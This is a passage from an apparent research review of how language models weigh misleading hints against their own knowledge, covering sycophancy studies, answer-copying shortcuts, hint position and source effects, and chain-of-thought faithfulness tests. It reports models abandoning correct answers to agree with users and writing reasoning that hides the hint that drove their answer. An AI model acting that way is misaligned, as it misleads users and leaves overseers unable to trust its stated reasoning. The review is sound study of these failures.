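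On the obscure questions, the average rating was 4.42 when models kept their answer and 2.98 when they followed the source. Each extra point lowered the odds of following the source by about 38%. Fame no longer predicted whether models followed the source within this group, so the ratings carried some information about the particular question.

But the ratings were a weak measure of what the models knew. Among obscure questions, the correlation between a model's rating and whether it had originally answered correctly was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Across all the questions, the ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama tracked how famous the subject was more closely than whether the model knew the fact. The models also gave their ratings after reading the source and reasoning about it, so a low rating may be a result of leaning towards the source rather than a reason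 for it.

A confidence rating can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. Claude recalled the comet Seki helped discover, but accepted the false claim and rated its confidence at 4. When the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge, it recalled the same comet, rejected the claim and again rated its confidence at 4.

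Over all the conditions, Claude's ratings had almost no correlation with its decisions. Jeripity Venkata explains this by noting that Claude often followed the document with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge, which cancelled out the normal pattern in other conditions. That can't be the full explanation, because on obscure questions the correlation was a strong −0.587 even with those prompts included. The overall figure also covers prompts that told Claude to answer only from the document, where a rating measures confidence in the document. Mixing these ratings with the others may have hidden a real relationship.

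Stated confidence can also influence what a model does next. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine open models reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of the reasoning. The model could keep reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help.

In all 18 combinations of model and task, the models used the tool more after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, but two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points. The changes had little to do with whether a model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model started using the tool on a question it got wrong alone, or stopped using it on one it got right alone. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate,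 only 2 points more than if the changes had been spread across questions at random.

The measure itself partly explains the poor result for the most responsive models, because a model that always obeyed the inserted sentence would do no better than chance. But less responsive models weren't consistently better. Without an inserted sentence, the models called the tool slightly more often on questions they would have got wrong, so they did have some useful information about their own ability.

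Calling a tool is different from following a hint, and the inserted sentences weren't the models' own judgements. But if the effect carries over to hints, a model that happens to write "I'm not sure" would be more likely to accept a user's hint of 86, even if it had just correctly worked out 96.

### A correlation without a comparison

None of these experiments shows a circuit that compares the model's confidence in its own answer with the reliability of the hint. If the hint added a fixed push toward its answer, it would also win more often when the model's own answer was weak. Even perfect use of hints wouldn't show that the model makes a comparison, because an ideal predictor only has to add two numbers. Low confidence and reliance on the hint could also have a common cause. An unfamiliar subject, such as an obscure film, may both weaken the model's own answer and draw more attention to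 the sentence about it.

*Entropy neurons* may link confidence to copying. They make up a tiny part of the last layer and change how widely the model spreads its probabilities, with little effect on how it ranks the tokens. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons hold back copying, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

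Tighidet and colleagues fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activity in Phi-1.5, a small model. Where the model had given neither the remembered answer nor the copied one, it switched to copying in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. Where it had given the remembered answer, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The entropy neurons seem to restrain copying, but they rarely determined whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt. Tighidet and colleagues didn't test whether the restraint grows with the model's confidence, as it would in a circuit that compares memory with the prompt.

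Researchers could look for such a circuit by measuring how far a hint shifts the margin on questions that are easy for the model and on questions that are hard for it. If the effects add up, the shift should be about the same on both. If the model gives less weight to hints when it is confident, the shift should be smaller on the easy questions. Researchers would then have to change the confidence signal without changing the support for the model's own answer, and check whether the heads that carry the hint contribute less.

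Redirection predicts the reverse. If a hint stops the model from fetching or computing its own answer, that answer loses all the support it would have had, and the loss is larger when the answer is strong. In the invented example of the familiar sum, a hint that adds 2.6 to the wrong answer and also removes the 9.0 behind the right one shifts the margin by 11.6. High confidence without the hint would then not protect the correct answer.

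## When the hint wins although the model can compute the answer

The low-confidence explanation holds on average. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models follow a suggestion more often when their answer without it was wrong. But in a fair number of switches, the model still abandons a correct answer. Some of these may also come from low confidence, since a model can be right but unsure. To show that a model followed a hint over an answer it could compute, researchers have to remove only the hint and check whether the model then answers correctly.

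### Copying the last number of a solution

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, used the assistant versions of three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Liu took problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and kept only those the model had solved when it wrote its own solution. Liu then put a finished solution at the start of the model's reply, followed by a marker that normally precedes the answer, so the model had to give the answer at once.

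Suppose the solution works out that Tom has 57 red marbles and ends with "57 + 39 = 96 marbles in total." Liu could change the earlier numbers and keep the 96, change the 96 to something like 124 and keep the rest, or cut the solution off before the sentence that first mentions 96. The models then gave the correct answer this often:

| What the model sees before it answers | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
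|---|---|---|---|
| The complete, correct solution | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The question without a solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(Gemma often fails even with the untouched solution, because it copes badly with this way of continuing a reply.)

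When the final number was wrong, Qwen repeated it in 92.4% of cases, Llama in 91.1% and Gemma in 57.4%. The correct steps before it made almost no difference to Qwen's accuracy, which was 7.3% when Liu changed all the numbers and 7.6% when only the last one was wrong. But Qwen could use those steps once the wrong number was removed. In about three quarters of the problems, one operation on the numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of these problems and 22.5% of the rest.

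The wrong number may have replaced correct answers that the models were unsure of. Even with nothing misleading in the text, Qwen failed on 60% of the problems, because it couldn't write out the last step before answering. The wrong number lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, Llama's by 10 and Gemma's by 5. Liu didn't measure the margins on those problems, and a model that gets 40% right is probably unsure about many of them. "Able to compute" may therefore mean only that the computing circuit contributes enough to produce the right answer when nothing in the text is misleading.

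But if the last number gave only a moderate push, the model should still have answered the problems with the largest margins correctly, and it did so for hardly any of them. Either the push is larger than nearly every margin or the number stops the model from computing the answer at all. Liu doesn't determine whether the model actively suppresses the computed answer or just copies the number instead.

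In one of Liu's experiments, switching off the five heads in Llama that attend most to the correct final number lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. The solutions in this experiment all ended in the correct number. Repeating the ablation with solutions that end in a wrong number would show whether the correct answer returns, as the summing account predicts.

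#### A number that looks like an answer

In another experiment, Liu left the whole solution and its correct answer in place and added a wrong number, X, at the end. The wording around X made a large difference to how often the models copied it:

| Text added after the correct solution | Qwen copies X | Llama copies X |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X" or similar | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
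| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

The models mostly take the last number that the text presents as an answer. X comes last in all four versions, so they don't just take the nearest number. Gemma copied wrong answers added in this way much less often, in 12% to 19% of cases on the problems where it could handle the format.

The larger models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were also more selective. Qwen copied the added number in 9.5% of cases and Llama in between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the number. But the correct answer still appears just before the added number, so a model can avoid the added number by copying the correct one, without computing anything. A different test gives better evidence that the larger Llama uses the steps. Changing the intermediate numbers while keeping the correct answer lowered its accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 0.4 points for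 the 1-billion-parameter version.

The shortcut exists before post-training, which supports Ameisen's bet. Keeping the correct final number in an otherwise corrupted solution raised accuracy by 73.0 points in base Qwen and 33.5 points in base Gemma. Base Llama showed almost no effect because it rarely answered in the right format. With four worked examples in the prompt, the effect rose to 97.5 points, though the examples also demonstrate copying. The shortcut normally does no harm, because solutions usually end with their result. When the three small assistants wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in 96% to 97% of cases.

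#### When the model reliably gets the answer without the hint

*The Last Word Often Wins* describes a similar test whose result is harder to explain by low confidence. Each solution had correct steps but ended with a line stating a wrong answer. Given the steps without that line, Qwen2.5-3B solved 58% of 200 problems, compared with 6% given only the question. When the line was included and strongly worded, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time. At most 13% of its answers were therefore correct, so on at least 45% of the problems the line overrode a correct answer that the model reaches without it.

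Qwen3-8B is a more extreme case. It was right 99.7% of the time when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line, yet it followed a wrong answer line in 73% of cases. It was therefore probably not following the line out of uncertainty. However, solutions in this collection usually also state the result of their last calculation, so the model may have had two numbers to copy and copied the one labelled as the answer.

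The results for Qwen2.5-7B conflict with Liu's. The model followed the wrong line in 59% of cases in one version of this test and in 100% with stronger wording, but it copied Liu's added number in only 9.5%. The difference may arise because Liu added the wrong number after the correct answer, whereas this test replaced the correct line with the wrong one. Running both tests on the same problems would check this explanation.

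### Registering an error and agreeing with it

A model that agrees with a false statement may have missed the error, or it may have noticed the error and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second possibility in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using evidence from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey ranked the attention heads of each model twice. The first ranking measured how much a head's output differs between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right. The second measured the same difference between false and true statements, using different facts and no user. The same heads tended to rank highest in both. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. The typical overlap across the models was two thirds.

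Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements by themselves hardly moved, from 69% to 70%. The heads' signal therefore helps the model to resist the user, and without it the model gives way far more often. (The paper also describes these heads as driving agreement, which is hard to square with this result.)

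The model may not have registered the error each time it agreed. The rankings average over many prompts, and Gemma resisted the user on 72% of them, so a signal that is clear on average could be weakest on the prompts where the model agreed. Comparing the signal's strength between prompts where the model agreed and prompts where it resisted would test this more directly. The model also judges isolated statements just as well without these heads, so its ability to recognise a falsehood must also depend on something else. Despite the paper's title, Pandey does not claim that the models know anything in the human sense.

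A comparison of two Llama models provides better evidence that a model can register an error and still agree. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share a base model but differ in post-training. The older model agreed with false beliefs in 39% of cases and the newer one in 3.5%. Yet the two rankings overlapped to a similar degree in both models, sharing 57 of the top 72 heads in the older model and 51 in the newer one. The large change was apparently in how the model uses the error signal.

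Pandey also cites an earlier finding by Danny Halawi and colleagues that is closer to a case of a copied answer overriding a computed one. When the examples in a prompt have false labels, a model's middle layers favour the correct label, but heads in later layers then copy the false one.

Even so, researchers may decode a signal that the model can't use, or that isn't knowledge at all. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen2.5-7B's activity whether its first answer to a question was correct, then applied it again after the user's next message. If the classifier detected truth, its score should have risen only when the answer became correct. But it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier seems to track whether the model is sticking to its answer, though this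 pattern didn't hold up on new questions in four of the other five models. There is stronger evidence that the model uses Pandey's signal, because removing it changes the model's behaviour, but it's still unclear what that signal represents.

### The sentence where a model gives in

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point at which models abandon an answer they could have given. Duszenko tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer, and for each model kept only the science questions it answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts. In the test, a user talked about something personal for several turns, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

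To measure how much one sentence of the reasoning mattered, Duszenko cut the text off just before it and just after it, and let the model finish 20 times from each point:

importance = share correct when cut before the sentence − share correct when cut after it

Duszenko calls a sentence a *sycophantic anchor* if it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the model based on Llama, 87% of the replies that agreed with the user contained at least one anchor, most often between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning.

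One of the clearest counterexamples these studies offer to the low-confidence explanation involves a question about what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation after mentioning that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. At first, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer was +5.4. It fell to −2.4 after the model wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's answer. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer was about 220 times as likely as the user's at first, but the user's became about 11 times as likely as the correct one.

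This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the method. The selection rule also includes questions that a model gets wrong 40% of the time, so low confidence could explain some of the other cases.

Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and isn't settled by the prompt. Classifiers that read the models' activity were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. But 68% is already well above chance, and the activity at the end of the prompt could also contain a bias that a simple classifier misses.

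In all four models, sycophantic anchors were easier to tell apart from neutral sentences than sentences that committed a model to the correct answer were. Duszenko suggests a *suppression hypothesis* to explain this, in which agreeing requires a model to suppress the correct answer and the suppression leaves a trace. If so, the difference should be larger when the model is more confident in the correct answer, and the trace should appear in the layers that select an answer. The study does not test either prediction.

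A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a classifier may be picking up what the sentence is about, since the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in the correct ones. In one of the four models, Falcon-H1R, a classifier that saw only the text did better than one that read the internal activity (75.9% against 67.2%). In the Llama model, the classifier that read the activity did clearly better, so wording doesn't explain all of the difference there. But without an intervention on the supposed suppression, we can't tell whether it causes the agreement.

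### Position, source and wording

If low confidence were the main reason that hints win, rewording or moving a hint shouldn't matter much on questions that a model reliably gets right. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on 300 four-option questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. In the main test, the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each answer and was wrong 0.9% of the time without a hint. Ni then added a hint, a short note favouring the wrong option most tempting to the model.

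A bare note such as "The answer is B" caused the most errors when it followed the options. The model was then wrong in 21.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% when the note was in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions at the start of the prompt. Adding a persuasive but false argument reversed the effect of position. The model was wrong in 67.2% of cases when the note came before the question and in 40.4% when it followed the options. A second, independently written prompt gave the same pattern.

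The bare note behaves like the last number in Liu's experiments. Similarly, in *The Last Word Often Wins*, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% when it was moved to a header above the question. An argument may work differently because the model can attend only to earlier text. An argument before the question can affect how the model processes the question and every option, while one after the options can't change what the model has already computed there. Ni didn't look inside the model, so this explanation is a guess.

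The source of the note also mattered. The error rate was about 10 points higher when the note came from the session organiser or a named professor than when it came from "another participant". With the false argument, this gap was about 25 points. The error rates for the organiser and the professor differed by less than two points. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) also found that an expert was the most effective source tested in each of four models.

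Other studies rank the sources differently. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models most often used hints that appealed to pleasing the user, in 45.5% of cases. They used hints from an authority in 40.9% of cases and hints from an expert in only 14.5%. Each kind of hint was worded differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the source. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, users' claims about their own expertise made almost no difference, perhaps because such claims influence models less than a third party's statement does. Models can also take odd sources seriously. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) quotes a model's reasoning that the user was probably not an expert, "but their dog is".

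#### Certainty and insistence

In Ni's experiment, "The answer is B" produced 16 points more errors than "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure", and 27 points more when a false argument followed. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found an even steeper effect in one model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. They gave it documents that contained the correct answer, along with a wrong answer that it had given earlier without them:

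| How the conversation stated the wrong answer | Replies that repeated it |
|---|---|
| The assistant had called it a best guess and said it wasn't sure | 7.5% |
| The assistant had said "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer | 27.5% |
| The user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it | 49.1% |

Nemotron answered 383 of the questions correctly when it had the documents but no hint. It still adopted the wrong answer on 21.4% of these when the earlier assistant turn stated it confidently, and on 43.3% when the user insisted. The researchers sampled only one reply per condition, so some of the changes are due to chance. But Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained only 18 when the confident statement was added, a difference too large to be due to chance.

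The insistent version differs from the others in three ways: the user makes the statement, claims to be certain and asks for confirmation. We can't tell from the experiment which of these matters most. Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than following the hint. With an insistent user, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, but the model declined to answer more often (8.3%) than it repeated the wrong answer (4.7%).

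Pressing a model without naming an answer is much less effective at moving it towards a particular answer than naming one. Tran separated the answer a user supplies from what the user says about the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated 81 wrong answers once. Asking again over three more turns corrected two of them, while supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%. When the user only said the model was wrong, its answers became less stable but no more accurate.

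#### An answer already in the conversation

Text that supports the correct answer can make a model less likely to follow a wrong hint. Ni tested this with questions that the model got right only some of the time. After the model had answered correctly, a note that gave a wrong answer without an argument led to an error in 27.6% of cases when the model couldn't see its earlier reply, and in 1.9% when it could see its full reasoning and answer. A false argument led to an error in 40.2% of cases without the earlier reply and 20.5% with it.

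The same text protected the answer about as well when it was labeled as another participant's solution. Kumaran and colleagues had found that a visible answer stopped protecting Gemma once they attributed it to another model, but they showed only the answer, whereas Ni also showed the reasoning. A visible reply protected wrong answers too, so a bare note with the correct answer led the model to fix 80.2% of its errors when the earlier reply was hidden and 23.3% when it was visible.

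### Model size and its limits as an explanation

Much of this evidence comes from small models, which is a serious limitation for the finding that models copy a solution's last number. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Qwen2.5 models followed the wrong answer line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest also solved every problem when the answer line was missing. Size isn't the only factor, because Phi-4 also has 14 billion parameters but followed the wrong line in 30% of cases.

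For hints from users and other sources, model size explains much less. Ni's model has 27 billion parameters. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion and a Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion, and both use about 3 billion for each token, but Nemotron adopted a confident wrong answer in 27.5% of replies and the Qwen model in 2.1%. Ni also reports a comparison by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra, in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of the correct answers from Qwen3.5-27B but less than 1% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

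*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak relation between how well models reason and how well they resist wrong suggestions. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises but were very vulnerable to a wrong justification written by another model. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. Differences in post-training are a likely reason, but none of these comparisons isolates their effect.

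Besides confidence, position, wording and source affect whether a hint wins. Ni's 300 questions show this most clearly, because the model and its initial confidence stayed the same throughout. A hedged note from another participant after the options led to errors in 6.6% of cases. A confident note from the organiser in the same place raised this to 49.9%, and moving that note before the question and adding a false argument raised it to 90.0%. Ni didn't report the margins without the notes, so it is unclear whether the strongest notes outweighed a well-supported answer or kept the model from working it out.

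## Hints in models that reason in writing

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning that can run to hundreds of tokens, before they answer. The hint stays in the context throughout, so computing the answer and using the hint compete at every token. Each outcome also affects the text that later steps build on. For example, if a model uses the hint in its third sentence, its fourth sentence continues from reasoning that already relies on the hint.

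Reasoning in writing also lets a model compute things it can't compute in one pass through its layers. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Llama-3.1-8B artificial logic problems with several candidate answers. The model was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, which is no better than chance, and 51.1% of the time when it reasoned in writing.

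On a problem like this, the model has no answer of its own when it starts to write, so nothing competes with the hinted answer. A few hundred tokens later, the model may have a well-supported answer. Its confidence therefore depends on when a researcher measures it, and the model could adopt the hinted answer early on a question it would have solved by the end.

### Two routes from the hint to the answer

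If q is the question, h the hint and c one possible chain of thought, the probability of an answer a is

p(a | q, h) = sum of p(c | q, h) × p(a | q, h, c) over all chains c

The hint appears in both factors, so it can change the reasoning the model writes and the answer it gives at the end of that reasoning. In the cosine example, the hint affected the answer through the reasoning, by changing the value that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for the cosine.

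There are two accounts of how a hint changes the reasoning. On the *rationalisation* account, the model chooses the hinted answer before it writes anything, then produces a justification. On the *nudging* account, the hint makes the model slightly more likely to recall a fact that favours the hinted answer, or slightly less likely to question a step that supports it, and these small effects accumulate without the model having chosen an answer in advance.

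A hint's small effects on individual steps can add up to a large effect on the answer. Suppose a model reasons in 21 steps, each favouring either A or B, and gives the answer that more steps favour. If each step has a 40% chance of favouring B, the model answers B 17% of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 50%, the model answers B half the time. This calculation assumes the steps are independent. In a real chain of reasoning, a step that favours B probably makes the next one more likely to favour B too, which would strengthen the effect.

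### Moving hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how a hint acts as a chain progresses. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection. The hint was that a professor thought a particular wrong option was the answer. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model gave the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they chose one chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

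They then cut each chain off after its first sentence, after its second, and so on. They pasted each partial chain into a prompt with the question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. This resembles patching, but with text instead of internal activity. Since the hint is gone, any extra support for the hinted answer must come from the pasted sentences.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning chain was pasted in. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also used the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning", a genuine but biased process. They add that hints fail to change a model's answer more than 80% of the time, but that figure gives little information about the cases where a hint succeeds.

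The experiment shows that the hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, but it doesn't rule out rationalisation. A model that chose B at the start and then argued for it would also write sentences that make B more likely, and the share would still rise gradually. The researchers also selected chains that end in the hinted answer, so the share was bound to be high by the last sentences. They could repeat the procedure with unhinted chains that reach the same wrong answer to see how much of the pattern is specific to hints.

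The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of nudging, because it comes from comparing chains with and without a hint. The drop may not hold generally, because in the puzzles Cornish and Rogers used, a wrong note made DeepSeek R1 double-check its reasoning more often.

The gradual rise also seems to conflict with Duszenko's finding that a single sentence often cuts the share of correct answers by half or more. This may be because the user's suggestion stayed in the conversation in Duszenko's test, so a sentence supporting the suggestion could combine with it to influence the answer. The models and questions also differed.

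### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on its answer before it writes anything, that answer should already be readable in its internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five assistant models with up to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models yes-or-no questions without hints and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' activity at the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

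The AUC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. The models apparently had an answer from the start on the easier tasks but worked out more of the answer in writing on the harder one.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along the probe's direction, towards the opposite answer, as the models wrote. This changed the answer more often than pushing in a random direction did. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the opposite answer, which suggests that the push acted through the reasoning. For example, one model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them, which suggests that the push bypassed the reasoning. However, the researchers kept pushing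 at the tokens where the model stated its answer, which could produce such conclusions by itself. The same method had little success in changing a reasoning model's answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Therefore I am. I Think*, which studied a different choice, whether reasoning models call a tool. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

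But an answer can be predictable before it is settled. In the invented example, if each of the 21 steps has a 70% chance of favouring B, the model answers B 97% of the time. A probe that detected this bias at the start would predict the answer almost perfectly, even though none of the steps had been decided yet.

Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes to hinted questions, leaving out replies that openly mentioned the hint. Before the model began reasoning, the probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. These predictions were clearly better than chance, but the reasoning could still substantially affect the outcome.

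They also tracked the hinted option through the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. A probe on one middle layer identified it with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle. This dip counts against a simple version of the rationalisation account, on which the hinted answer should stay readable throughout, but it may come from the method. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance at finding the final answer in long chains, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded.

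The recovery near the end is ambiguous too, because a probe may detect only the word the model is about to write, not an answer it has settled on. Han and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases but the model's final answer in only 22.1%, close to chance (18.6%). But on MMLU questions, with a different model and a different kind of probe, they found the final answer easier to read than the next option the model would mention.

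Boppana and colleagues provide evidence that models reach their final answers earlier on easier questions. They interrupted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at various points and made the models answer immediately. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the models often gave their eventual answer from the beginning, well before a reader of the text could tell what it would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers matched the final one much less often, and agreement increased gradually as the reasoning continued. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe reached high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

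Those questions had no hints, but the pattern suggests when each account is more likely to apply. On an easy question, a misleading hint has to displace an answer that the model reaches almost immediately. On a hard one, the model works out the answer as it reasons, so the hint can influence many more steps.

### What hint-mention tests measure

Most research on hinted reasoning looks only at the text. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. The switch is evidence that the hint mattered, but neither the switch nor the count shows how the hint affected the answer. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, researchers count a model that copied the answer the same way as one that the hint nudged towards it.

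The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and code that seemed to leak the answer key. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so these models weren't simply copying the answer to shorten their reasoning.

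Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. The measured rate also depends on how researchers classify the texts, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

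A July 2026 replication of the Anthropic test covered thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude. Anthropic had written that its recent models rarely used such hints, but every model in the replication followed some wrong ones. The models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, but in all thirty, the chain of thought more often mentioned and relied on a followed hint when the hint was wrong. The median gap was about 34 percentage points.

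Part of this gap comes from the design. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it, and some models solve such a question on a second attempt anyway. Removing every question that a model solved in any of five attempts without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points. (Many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their rates aren't comparable with those of older models.)

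The remaining gap makes sense if a chain of thought mostly contains what the model needs to work out. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own steps, and the model has to deal with the conflict somewhere. A correct hint may only steer it towards a sound argument it could have found anyway. DeepSeek R1 showed the same difference on Cornish and Rogers's puzzles, mentioning nearly all the wrong notes and almost none of the correct ones. A model that follows a correct hint without mentioning it may therefore have computed the answer with some help from the hint, and a hint-mention test can't distinguish this from copying.

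### Hints that take work to use

If models write down the steps they need to reach an answer, they should mention a hint more often when it takes work to use. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on maths and logic problems without answer options. Some hints stated the answer directly. Others gave only an arithmetic expression with two or four operations, which the model had to evaluate to get the answer.

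The models often acknowledged fewer than 10% of correct hints that stated the answer, but more than 80% of those that gave an expression. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a professor's correct answer raised Gemini's accuracy from 68% to 94%, and Gemini never acknowledged it. When the professor gave an expression with two operations, Gemini acknowledged it in 78% of its replies, but its accuracy was only 75%.

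A model can copy a stated answer without writing anything about it, but it may have to write out its working to evaluate an expression. Hints given as expressions are also more likely to count as acknowledged, because the measure includes any reasoning that engages with the hint, such as working out the expression. The effect was weaker in GPT-4o, which acknowledged 14% of the correct two-operation hints on AIME and 26% on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers.

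This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Besides the effort a hint requires, how it is presented also matters. On logic problems, the models acknowledged 17% to 47% of the hints attributed to a professor but only 1% to 3% of those labelled as restricted data, even though the restricted data led to higher accuracy. Marioriyad and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from admitting that they used confidential information.

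### Is a silent chain unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint-mention tests fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. An explanation is *unfaithful* if it doesn't match how the model reached its answer, and *incomplete* if it matches but leaves something out. A chain of thought compresses much parallel processing into a few sentences, so it always omits some of the influences on the answer.

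To test whether silent chains were merely incomplete, they sampled each hinted question 128 times and kept the replies that switched to the hinted answer. If c of n such replies mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k replies drawn at random mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's hint and 16 draws, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or in the form of black squares marking an option, extra draws hardly helped.

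The figure for Gemma is less impressive than it looks. If each reply had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, a set of 16 replies would include at least one mention 90% of the time. So Gemma can mention the hint, but that doesn't mean the chains that don't mention it are otherwise accurate. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

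Their mediation analysis is more informative, because it separates the two routes in the formula at the start of this section. For the *direct effect*, they kept the reasoning from the unhinted prompt, added the hint to the question and measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. For the *indirect effect*, they left the hint out of the question and substituted the reasoning that the model had written with the hint in view. They used chains that didn't mention the hint:

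direct effect = average of p(a | q, h, c) − p(a | q, c)

indirect effect = average of p(a | q, c′) − p(a | q, c)

Here a is the hinted answer, c is the chain written without the hint and c′ is the chain written with it.

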